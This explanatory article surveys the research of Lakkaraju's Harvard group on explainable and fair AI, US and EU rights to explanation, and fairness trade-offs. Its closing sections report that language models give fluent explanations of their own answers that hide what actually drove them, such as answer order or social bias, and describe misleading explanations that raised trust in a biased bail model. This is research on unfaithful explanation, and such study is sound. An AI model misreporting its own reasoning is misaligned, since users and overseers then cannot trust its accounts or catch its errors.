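# Himabindu Lakkaraju and Harvard's AI4LIFE group on AI regulation: explanations, fairness and advice to policymakers

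## The group, the Blueprint and the laws that ask for explanations

AI4LIFE is a research group at Harvard University that studies whether people can understand, check and safely rely on artificial intelligence in decisions about matters such as lending, medical care and bail. Its leader, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju, describes her field as "trustworthy and regulatable AI", and one of her stated aims is to understand and narrow the gaps between AI research and regulation. One of these gaps concerns explanations. Several laws now entitle people to reasons for automated decisions, but computer scientists disagree about whether current methods can supply them.

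In the usual example, a woman applies for a loan, the lender's software refuses her, and she asks why. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants to specific reasons since the 1970s, and European law gives them comparable rights. Lawyers call this a right to explanation. The lender may want to answer her but not know how, because a modern credit model can combine hundreds of inputs through many thousands of numerical settings. A training process chose those settings, no employee wrote them down as policy, and a printout of them would not tell her why she was refused.

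### Kinds of explanation

The lender could avoid the difficulty with an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read directly. For example, the model could refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, and approve everyone else. If the applicant's debts are 45 percent of income, the second rule fully explains the refusal.

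If the lender keeps its complex model, it needs a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. These explanations are usually approximations, so they can be wrong.

One common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its importance to the output. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 1 and approves anyone above 0.50. The average applicant gets 0.70, but one applicant gets 0.45, a shortfall of 0.25. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, divides up the shortfall by adding her details one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each. Suppose only her debts and her short time in her job matter. With her debts alone, the model's expected score falls to 0.56. With only her time in the job, it falls to 0.63. With both, it is 0.45. Her debts therefore lower her score by 0.14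 when they are added first and 0.18 when they are added second, an average of 0.16. Her time in the job lowers it by 0.07 or 0.11, an average of 0.09, and the two averages add up to the shortfall of 0.25.

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the importance scores. Because the two methods compute different things, they can explain the same refusal differently.

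She can't tell from either set of scores what level of debt would have been acceptable. She needs a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the model would have approved the loan if her debts had been 38 percent of her income. The usual way to find a counterfactual is to search for the smallest change that moves the score past the approval threshold. Which change is smallest depends on how you weigh a drop in debt against an extra year in a job, so one refusal normally has several correct counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to send her.

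Some counterfactual explanations are useless to an applicant who has been refused. "You would have been approved had you been ten years older" may be true of the model, but she can't act on it. Recourse is narrower and covers only steps that a person can actually take to turn the refusal into an approval, such as paying off a particular debt.

### Lakkaraju and her group

Lakkaraju finished her doctorate at Stanford in 2018 and joined the Harvard faculty in January 2020. The CV on her website has entries up to 2025 and lists her as an assistant professor, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. It names eleven current advisees, three of them postdoctoral fellows.

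Her early work was on models that people can read, such as the "interpretable decision sets" of 2016, which are collections of if-then rules. She also co-wrote, with four others, a 2018 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that compared judges' bail decisions with a machine's predictions. Many of her papers from 2020 onwards are about how post hoc explanations fail, among them *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. She therefore came to the policy debate after years of finding flaws in the tools that a lender would use to explain a decision to an applicant.

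In 2021 Lakkaraju spoke at a workshop on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then drafting. In 2022 the US government selected her for its National AI Advisory Committee, but her citizenship status prevented her from serving. In 2023 she helped organise the first workshop on "Regulatable ML" at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and she chaired the second in 2024. In January 2024 she spoke at a National Science Foundation workshop on contestability, or how people can challenge automated decisions about them. She spoke that March at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and in September at workshops on AI regulation in India and Singapore.

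This record consists of invitations, and she could not take up the only official position on it. Nothing in it connects her advice to a change in any agency's rules. Companies that such rules would bind have paid for part of her work. Her CV lists $600,000 from Google and $110,000 from JP Morgan, alongside a $550,664 career award from the National Science Foundation. From June 2021 to November 2022 she also advised Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models. Such ties are ordinary for an American computer scientist, and papers on how explanation tools fail are unlikely to help the firms that sell them.

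### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The policy document that the group has studied most closely is American and has no legal force. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. It sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and they accept that the tests may lead them not to deploy it at all.
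- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers look for unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics that the law protects (researchers call these sensitive attributes), including differences that creep in through proxies.
- Data privacy: systems collect only the data strictly necessary for the context, and their operators respect people's decisions about its use and deletion.
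- Notice and explanation: people know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people can opt out "where appropriate" and can reach a person who is able to put an error right.

The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The Blueprint lists credit as an example. For each principle, a technical companion gives the reasons for it, the practical steps people should expect of a system, and examples of the principle in practice. The White House offered these steps as a starting point for later technical standards adapted to each sector.

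The fourth principle matters most for the loan applicant. The White House Blueprint calls for explanations that are "technically valid, meaningful and useful", even when the automated system was only one input to the decision. A clear and friendly letter that misreported the basis for the model's output would not be technically valid. The Blueprint is much less demanding about the government's own conduct. It acknowledges that the principles may be inappropriate "in whole or in part" for some agency missions, and that police may need to limit notice to protect their sources and methods.

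Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worked in the White House science office in 2021 and 2022 and was one of the Blueprint's authors. He later worked with Lakkaraju and two of her doctoral students, Alex Oesterling and Usha Bhalla, on a 2024 working paper about how to put the principles into practice. The paper therefore benefits from his knowledge of what the drafters meant, but it is also partly a defence of a document he helped write.

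Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of the fifteen federal departments for signs that they had followed the Blueprint, starting a year after its publication. Five departments had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The paper counts twelve departments that had done work in line with at least one principle, though its footnote names only two exceptions, which would make it thirteen. Much of that work had begun before the Blueprint was published. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, had published an AI strategy in January 2021, partly in response to executive orders from the first Trump administration. Lage and colleagues could not tie any department's action to the Blueprint and judged its impact "limited to non-existent".

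The count of five is sound, but the inference from it is weaker. Officials who took an idea from an advisory paper had no reason to cite it, as the researchers acknowledge, and the researchers interviewed nobody. The Blueprint also clearly influenced one binding policy. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI, and he named the Blueprint as one source for them. The budget office did so in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which bound agencies. The memorandum briefly gave some of the Blueprint's principles force within the federal government, though they never bound private lenders.

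President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a revision of the budget office's guidance. A new memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the old one in April 2025. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into a single "high-impact" category, and kept the requirements for testing before deployment, human oversight and a route of appeal for those systems. A version of the Blueprint's fifth principle therefore remained in federal guidance. The Blueprint itself did not need to be repealed. The National Archives hosts it on a copy of the Biden White House website, under a banner that describes the contents as historical material "frozen in time".

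### The European right to an explanation

The applicant's question has its firmest legal backing in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are lawful, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, in most cases, a human review. Lawyers disputed for years whether this included a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an Austrian credit check. It ruled that the person can require the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a copy of the algorithm is not enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell her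 the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC counts it as a success of its own lobbying. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can claim "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The deployer,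 here the lender, must provide the explanation, even if it bought the model from somebody else and knows little about how the model works.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR provision covers decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 mainly adds decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer sign off on the score.

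The applicant cannot use it yet, however. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 with it, but the EU had already published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules defining high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces the amending law from a European Commission proposal in November 2025 to publication on 24 July 2026, and cites late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules will apply to the uses in Annex III.

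The Commission explained in a presentation on the proposal, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect until the classification rules apply, because until then no system is high-risk and nobody has a duty to explain. The final law kept that structure, so in December 2026 the right to an explanation under the AI Act is in force but cannot be used for another year.

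Some borrowers could wait longer. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this rule would let a bank run an old scoring model into 2028 and beyond without having to give an Article 86 explanation, though the GDPR would still apply.

### Colorado's new law

The newest general duty in the United States comes from Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the replacement, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, so it too covers cases in which a human makes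 the final decision. It requires certain disclosures after an "adverse outcome". The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* defines that term to include decisions that deny, terminate or materially reduce a consumer's access to something.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that day on, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* still gave that date in July 2026. Consumers cannot sue under the disclosure requirements. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The attorney general must also adopt rules by the effective date on what the disclosure after an adverse outcome must contain,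 and how much of a reason a rejected Coloradan gets will depend on those rules.

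## Turning the Blueprint's principles into working practice

Anyone who wants to follow the Blueprint still has to connect its practical steps to actual methods. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) attempted this in a fifteen-page paper, *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They complain that practitioners lack detailed guidance and find the technical papers that could help them hard to read. They therefore summarise the research in plain language for practitioners. For researchers and policymakers, they list regulators' expectations that no method yet meets.

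For each of the five principles in turn, they state the rule, survey the available methods, discuss generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), list what an organisation should report, and end with the gaps in the research.

The safety principle requires a developer to check whether a model still works on people unlike those in its training data. A lender that trained its model in good economic years can compare each month's applications with the old ones to detect changes in incomes or debts. But it won't know whether those changes have made its decisions worse until enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

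Differential privacy is one established way to apply the Blueprint's privacy principle. The developer adds random noise during training, so that the process would be almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without any one person's record. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for small groups. Differential privacy also does little for a customer who later wants her record deleted. The developer then needs machine unlearning, which removes the influence of her data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

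Human fallback requires deciding which cases to send to a person. A lender with an approval threshold of 0.50 could send every applicant who scores between 0.45 and 0.55 to a loan officer. This would cover borderline cases but miss applicants whose scores are wrong and far from the threshold, who may need human review most.

### Fairness in four decisions

Oesterling and colleagues guide readers through four decisions about fairness: whether to use sensitive attributes, which definition to adopt, how to measure it, and where in the development process to intervene.

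Deleting age from an employer's data rarely stops a hiring model from discriminating by age, because other inputs reveal it. A graduation year, for example, reveals it almost exactly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such inputs "redundant encodings". The employer can keep age out of the model's inputs and still hold it separately for testing, because without it nobody can calculate how the model treats each age group.

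The choice of definition is harder. Let Ŷ be the model's decision (1 for hire), Y the truth about the applicant (1 for qualified), and A the sensitive attribute, here the age group. Demographic parity requires the same hiring rate in any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the same hiring rate among qualified people only:

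P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

In this adaptation of the working paper's hiring example, an employer has 12 posts and 400 applicants, 100 in each of four age groups, and hires only qualified people.

| Age group | Qualified applicants | Posts under demographic parity | Posts under equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 to 44 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 45 to 59 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
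| 60 and over | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Under parity, every group has a hiring rate of 3 percent, but qualified applicants have a 25 percent chance of a post if they are under 30 and a 75 percent chance if they are older. Under equality of opportunity, every qualified applicant has a 50 percent chance, and those under 30 take half the posts. Meeting both definitions would mean filling at least six of the 12 posts with unqualified people.

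Hardt and colleagues object that parity lets a company pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when the company has little data on one group. Parity would also rule out a perfect predictor wherever the groups really differ. But equality of opportunity can clash with the "80% rule" in the legal literature, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of discrimination. In the example, the older groups' rate is a third of the youngest group's.

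Equality of opportunity also depends on the label "qualified" being accurate. If that label comes from managers who underrate older staff, each older group may really have eight qualified people, and the 6-2-2-2 split would hide the unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with arrest records. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, even if the residents break the law no more often than people elsewhere.

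Their own definition, counterfactual fairness, concerns individuals and not group rates. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where she belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X is her other observed details, and Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision she would have received if her group had been a′. The two sides must be equal for every decision y and every alternative group a′.

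The working paper puts this more simply, saying that changing an applicant's age should not change the decision. Read literally, this is a much weaker test. Suppose a model ignores age and hires anyone with at least 20 years' experience. It would still hire a 50-year-old with 25 years of experience if the age on her form were changed to 30. The model therefore passes the test, even though no real 30-year-old has 25 years of experience.

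The causal definition takes more work because the analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how age affects everything else. She uses the applicant's record to infer the background traits that age did not cause, such as diligence, then sets the age to 30 and recalculates the rest, including experience. The applicant now has perhaps five years of experience. The model being tested rejects her, so it fails the test. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the same point about loans and gender. Gender affects job opportunities, so changing only the gender on an application does not describe how the person would have been with a different gender.

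Leaving out a protected attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges that group. If it also uses race, it can distinguish the group's preference for red from aggressive driving and, in a simple linear model, charge fairly.

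I doubt many employers could apply the full causal definition to hiring, because it counts a preference for experience as age discrimination. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some effects of the attribute and forbid others, but somebody has to decide which effects to permit. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the more general point that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. The working paper's version is easy to run and can catch a model that uses age directly, but passing it is weak evidence that a model is fair.

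Measurement is unreliable when groups are small. In the hiring example, hiring one more of a group's four qualified members raises its rate from 50 to 75 percent. An employer would need many rounds of hiring to distinguish bias in the model from chance.

Developers who find a gap can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can correct imbalances in the data, for instance by giving more weight to records from an underrepresented group. During training, they can add a penalty for unequal treatment to the error that the model minimises. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues' method does this by setting a cut-off score for each group, with some randomness where necessary, so that the error rates match. However, the system needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and an employer that openly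 used different cut-offs by age would risk a discrimination claim.

### When equally accurate models disagree

After making all four decisions, an employer may still have several models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) on COMPAS, a much-studied set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending. A model 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, the prediction depended on which competing model the developer picked.

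Two models that give yes-or-no answers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about her. If the best model errs on 30 percent of people and another errs on 31 percent, they can disagree on at most 61 percent. Multiplicity can therefore be greatest where prediction is hardest, as it is for crime.

Severe multiplicity is not inevitable even there. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, with data on more than 17,500 releases. The predictions of their similarly accurate models conflicted far less than in the theoretical worst case. Where predictions still conflict, they propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one good model approves, but it would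 have to accept more defaults.

Multiplicity also makes fairness audits less reliable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that randomness in training alone can substantially change a model's fairness scores between runs, and that developers can improve a model's apparent fairness through their design and evaluation choices. An auditor who sees only one run and one set of choices may therefore certify a model based on an unrepresentative score. A human often makes the final decision, so it is less clear how much this affects the people concerned. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had generally not tested whether arbitrary differences between models change those decisions.

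### Conflicts between the principles

The Blueprint's limit on data collection conflicts with its call to check for discrimination, because operators can't compare groups without sensitive data. An employer can reasonably argue that it needs the data to test for fairness, but it then holds details that could seriously harm people if they leaked.

Deletion rights, which the GDPR and California's privacy law grant, can conflict with fairness. If members of a minority group are especially likely to ask a company to delete their records, its model has less data about them and may serve them worse, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) found in *Fair Machine Unlearning* that most of the efficient unlearning methods cannot handle a model trained with a fairness penalty. Those methods assume that each record contributes a separate term to the error that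 the model minimises. A fairness penalty compares records across groups, so deleting a record also requires removing it from all its comparisons.

Their method recalculates the comparisons and corrects the model in one step. On three datasets it stayed close to full retraining in accuracy and fairness, and it ran 2 to 20 times as fast. They tested it only on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. It also can't help much once almost all of a group's records have been deleted. In one dataset the minority made up 10 percent of the records, and the fairness results became erratic when deletions reached that level. Models produced by ordinary unlearning methods became fairer on that dataset as minority records were deleted, so concentrated deletions don't always reduce fairness.

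Deleting data can also lead a lender to break a promise to an applicant. Suppose a lender tells her that she would get the loan if she earned $5,000 more. While she works towards this, other customers delete their data, the lender updates its model, and the new model rejects her at the higher salary. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) found that removing as few as two training records could invalidate up to 95 percent of the recourse that popular methods produced.

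Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, designed a method called ROCERF to produce recourse that stays valid after deletions. ROCERF estimates how much the loss of each record would lower the applicant's new score, adds up the largest few reductions, and looks for the smallest change that would still keep her above the threshold. This avoids retraining the model for every possible set of deletions, which would mean about 8 trillion models for five deletions from 1,000 records. If the threshold is 0.50 and the worst five deletions could lower her score by 0.03, ROCERF looks for a change that raises it to 0.53. She therefore has to do a little more to allow for other people's deletions. For logistic regression, the researchers proved that this extra effort is at most proportional to the share of records deleted, provided that a suitable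 change exists.

They tested ROCERF on German Credit (1,000 loan customers), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with details of their education and work). For each rejected person in the test data, they calculated recourse with ROCERF and with three existing methods. Then they randomly deleted 0.5 to 5 percent of the training records, retrained the model, and checked whether the recourse still worked. They repeated this 100 times for each level of deletion.

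With logistic regression, ROCERF's recourse stayed valid 100 percent of the time in almost every setting, while each rival's validity dropped significantly in at least some settings. The table shows the cost of recourse, which is the average distance between a person's current details and the ones she would need, for ROCERF and for the rival with the lowest average. That rival looks for the smallest change and leaves no safety margin.

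| Dataset | Logistic regression: cheapest rival | Logistic regression: ROCERF | Neural network: cheapest rival | Neural network: ROCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
| Adult | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 4.06 |

With logistic regression on the two larger datasets, protecting recourse against data deletion adds only 10 to 12 percent to the changes applicants would have to make. With neural networks, they would have to change two to four times as much, and the benefit is less certain. ROCERF clearly beat its rivals on COMPAS, but on Adult it only matched an older method that guards against small changes in the model generally. On German Credit, another rival kept more recourse valid but required larger changes from applicants. That comparison means little, because the neural network had rejected only 27 people in the test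 data. After larger deletions, every method's recourse became 100 percent valid, possibly because the retrained models had started approving all of these people.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that a lender can enforce both rights at once. Their evidence supports this for simple models with plenty of data. But their experiments deleted records at random, and the danger is greatest when a few influential records disappear. Lenders also update their models for many other reasons, such as a recession, and ROCERF does not guard against those changes. A lender could solve much of the applicant's problem without any mathematics by promising to honour its earlier answer for, say, a year.

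Explanations can also be better for some groups than for others. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a medical model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but hide it for female ones, doctors will trust the model too much when they treat women. The researchers tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on three datasets and two kinds of model. They compared the explanations by sex or race on measures such as how accurately each one reflected the model and how many inputs it listed.

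The gap between groups was statistically significant in 30 of 162 comparisons, or 18.5 percent. Chance alone would produce about eight, so the problem is probably real. But 11 of the 30 concerned the number of inputs listed, which the researchers say is not unfair in itself. They also report at least one significant gap in 56 percent of the combinations of method, model and dataset, a figure that is high partly because each combination had four or five chances to show one. No patients or doctors took part, so the harm in the medical example remains hypothetical.

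### The paper as a manual

Oesterling and colleagues call their working paper a starting point for practitioners, which seems right. An employer who reads it will know to choose a definition of fairness before testing a model, and will see that deleting the age column does very little to make the model fair. But the paper is not a compliance standard, so the employer can't cite it as proof that it treated applicants fairly.

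It also gives no rule for settling these conflicts. If honouring deletion requests makes a model less fair, for example, the reader doesn't learn which principle should give way. A short survey could not easily settle this for every industry, and some of these choices belong to legislators. Still, the omission is disappointing because Venkatasubramanian helped write the Blueprint and was unusually well placed to explain what its drafters would have given up first.

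The passages on generative AI have probably aged most. They date from July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The group has since published on privacy and explanation for language models. ML Anthology's *Lakkaraju, Himabindu* lists a 2025 paper on extracting data at scale from AI systems that look up documents before they answer. It also lists a 2026 paper by Bhalla, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and two others on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. At a minimum, the working paper's survey of privacy risks and explanation tools for language models needs to include this work. Oesterling and colleagues invited feedback on their draft, but as of March 2026 they had not posted a second version on the preprint server.

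## What a legal duty to explain can and cannot deliver

Lakkaraju supports a right to explanation but doubts that current methods can satisfy it. In a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, a fellowship programme she belongs to, she argues that a doctor must make the final decision because somebody has to answer for a treatment that goes wrong. To decide whether to accept or overrule a tool's output, the doctor needs to know which factors produced it. Lakkaraju applies this argument where the stakes are high and the tools are useful but fallible, as in diagnosis and lending, and doesn't think every decision needs an explanation.

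One of the interviewer's two objections was that people often make important decisions without giving reasons, so it seems odd to ask more of machines. Lakkaraju replied that people do have to account for their decisions in some settings, such as when a patient sues a hospital. She added that one person can make only so many bad decisions, while a tool can repeat its errors across a whole country. That scale is a good reason to regulate automated decisions closely, but a weaker reason to send each applicant an explanation, because an error that affects thousands of borrowers is easier to find in the lender's records than in one borrower's letter.

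The other objection was that the quality of a decision matters more than how someone reached it. Lakkaraju answers that explanations are useful because the tools will never be fully accurate, and people need to know when to overrule them. This assumes that explanations help people notice errors, which researchers have tested with mixed results.

Lakkaraju's doubts are about what explanation methods can do. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called for AI systems to be explainable. Lakkaraju told Time that there were "gaps between what the policymakers think we can do and the technical realities". One gap is that explanation tools often contradict each other.

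### Why explanations disagree

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are applied correctly. Suppose a lender computes an applicant's score as a² + 3b, where a measures her income and b her time in her job. If a = 2 and b = 2, her score is 4 + 6 = 10.

One method measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score rises when an input rises slightly. The rate is 2a = 4 for income and 3 for time in the job, so income ranks first. Another method measures how much each input contributes compared with a baseline of zero. Income contributes 4 points and time in the job contributes 6, so time in the job ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first is about what a small change would do and the second is about where her points came from.

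Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all the interviewees said the raw importance scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the model's score up or down.

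The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that two explanations have in common among their top k:

Feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If two top-five lists share four inputs, their feature agreement is 0.8. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists.

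They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. On COMPAS, which has seven inputs in this version, they compared top-five lists. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71. A high score on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. The methods agreed less on the stricter measures, and they also agreed less on German Credit, which has 20 inputs. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

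On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, had a feature agreement of 0.95. The rankings from two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

On COMPAS, the four methods based on gradients (rates of change) split into two pairs. The two that mainly measure sensitivity agreed strongly with each other, as did the two that estimate contributions, but each pair disagreed strongly with the other. This matches the invented example and suggests that much of the disagreement came from the methods measuring different things. Another possible cause, suggested by Krishna and colleagues, is that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may get them wrong in different ways.

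Finally, they showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP two-thirds of the time. Some cited a method's theory or how new it was, some said one explanation matched their intuition, and others said LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. Few of these reasons bear on whether the chosen explanation was right about that defendant.

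The study's most quoted figure is that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from 12 of 14 people. The finding is plausible, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting developers can adjust. This could spare a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

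### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are selecting for plausibility, which is how right an explanation sounds. The applicant needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually drove the output. Plausibility and faithfulness can diverge most when a model is badly flawed, because a faithful explanation of its strange behavior will sound implausible.

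Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make this problem worse because their explanations of their own answers are fluent. Lakkaraju calls them "deceptively explainable" in the AI2050 interview. She says that doctors find these explanations convincing, but that changing the factors cited in an explanation sometimes leaves the model's answer unchanged. She blames training on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like.

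Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) make this argument in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* with an example from earlier research. Researchers asked a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It answered yes, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When they swapped the order of the two possible answers, it answered no, with the explanation that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned that the order affected the answer.

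The group then tried to make models' written reasoning more faithful. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured faithfulness by giving a model its own reasoning one step at a time and asking for an answer after each step. If the answer is already settled after the first step, the later steps probably did not produce it. The researchers tested three methods: putting examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt, training the model further on such examples, and altering its internal activity as it ran. The first two improved faithfulness slightly, but the gains did not carry over to other kinds of question. The third did very little.

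These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 3. The measure is also flawed, because a model that has memorised that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 is 120 will give the answer immediately and score badly, even if every step it writes is correct.

There is also some evidence against a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, and that larger models gave better explanations. The sample was small, and another language model judged the plausibility.

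Later work, including *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), still finds unfaithful explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) compared the concepts that a model's explanation implied had influenced its answer with those that actually had. To identify the actual influences, she used another model to rewrite each question with one concept changed, then measured how the answers shifted. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

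"Not always" allows that explanations may usually be faithful, but a lender or regulator would need to know which ones are, and there is no agreed way to tell. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use indirect tests. These tests are based on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models.

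### Do explanations help people overrule mistakes?

In the group's working paper, Oesterling and colleagues warn that explanations, "even if incorrect or misleading", can make users trust a system almost ten times as much. If so, explanations could discourage the corrections that Lakkaraju, in her second reply, wants them to support.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use. Only 9.1 percent of those who saw the model's actual rules trusted it, compared with 88 percent of those who saw a misleading explanation. A third group saw an explanation that disclosed the use of race and gender, and only 10 percent trusted the model.

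The tenfold increase therefore compares misled people with informed people. No group judged the model without seeing either its rules or an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explanations in general raise trust. The groups were also small, with about ten students in each. The 9.1 percent is one person in eleven, and one more yes would have halved the ratio.

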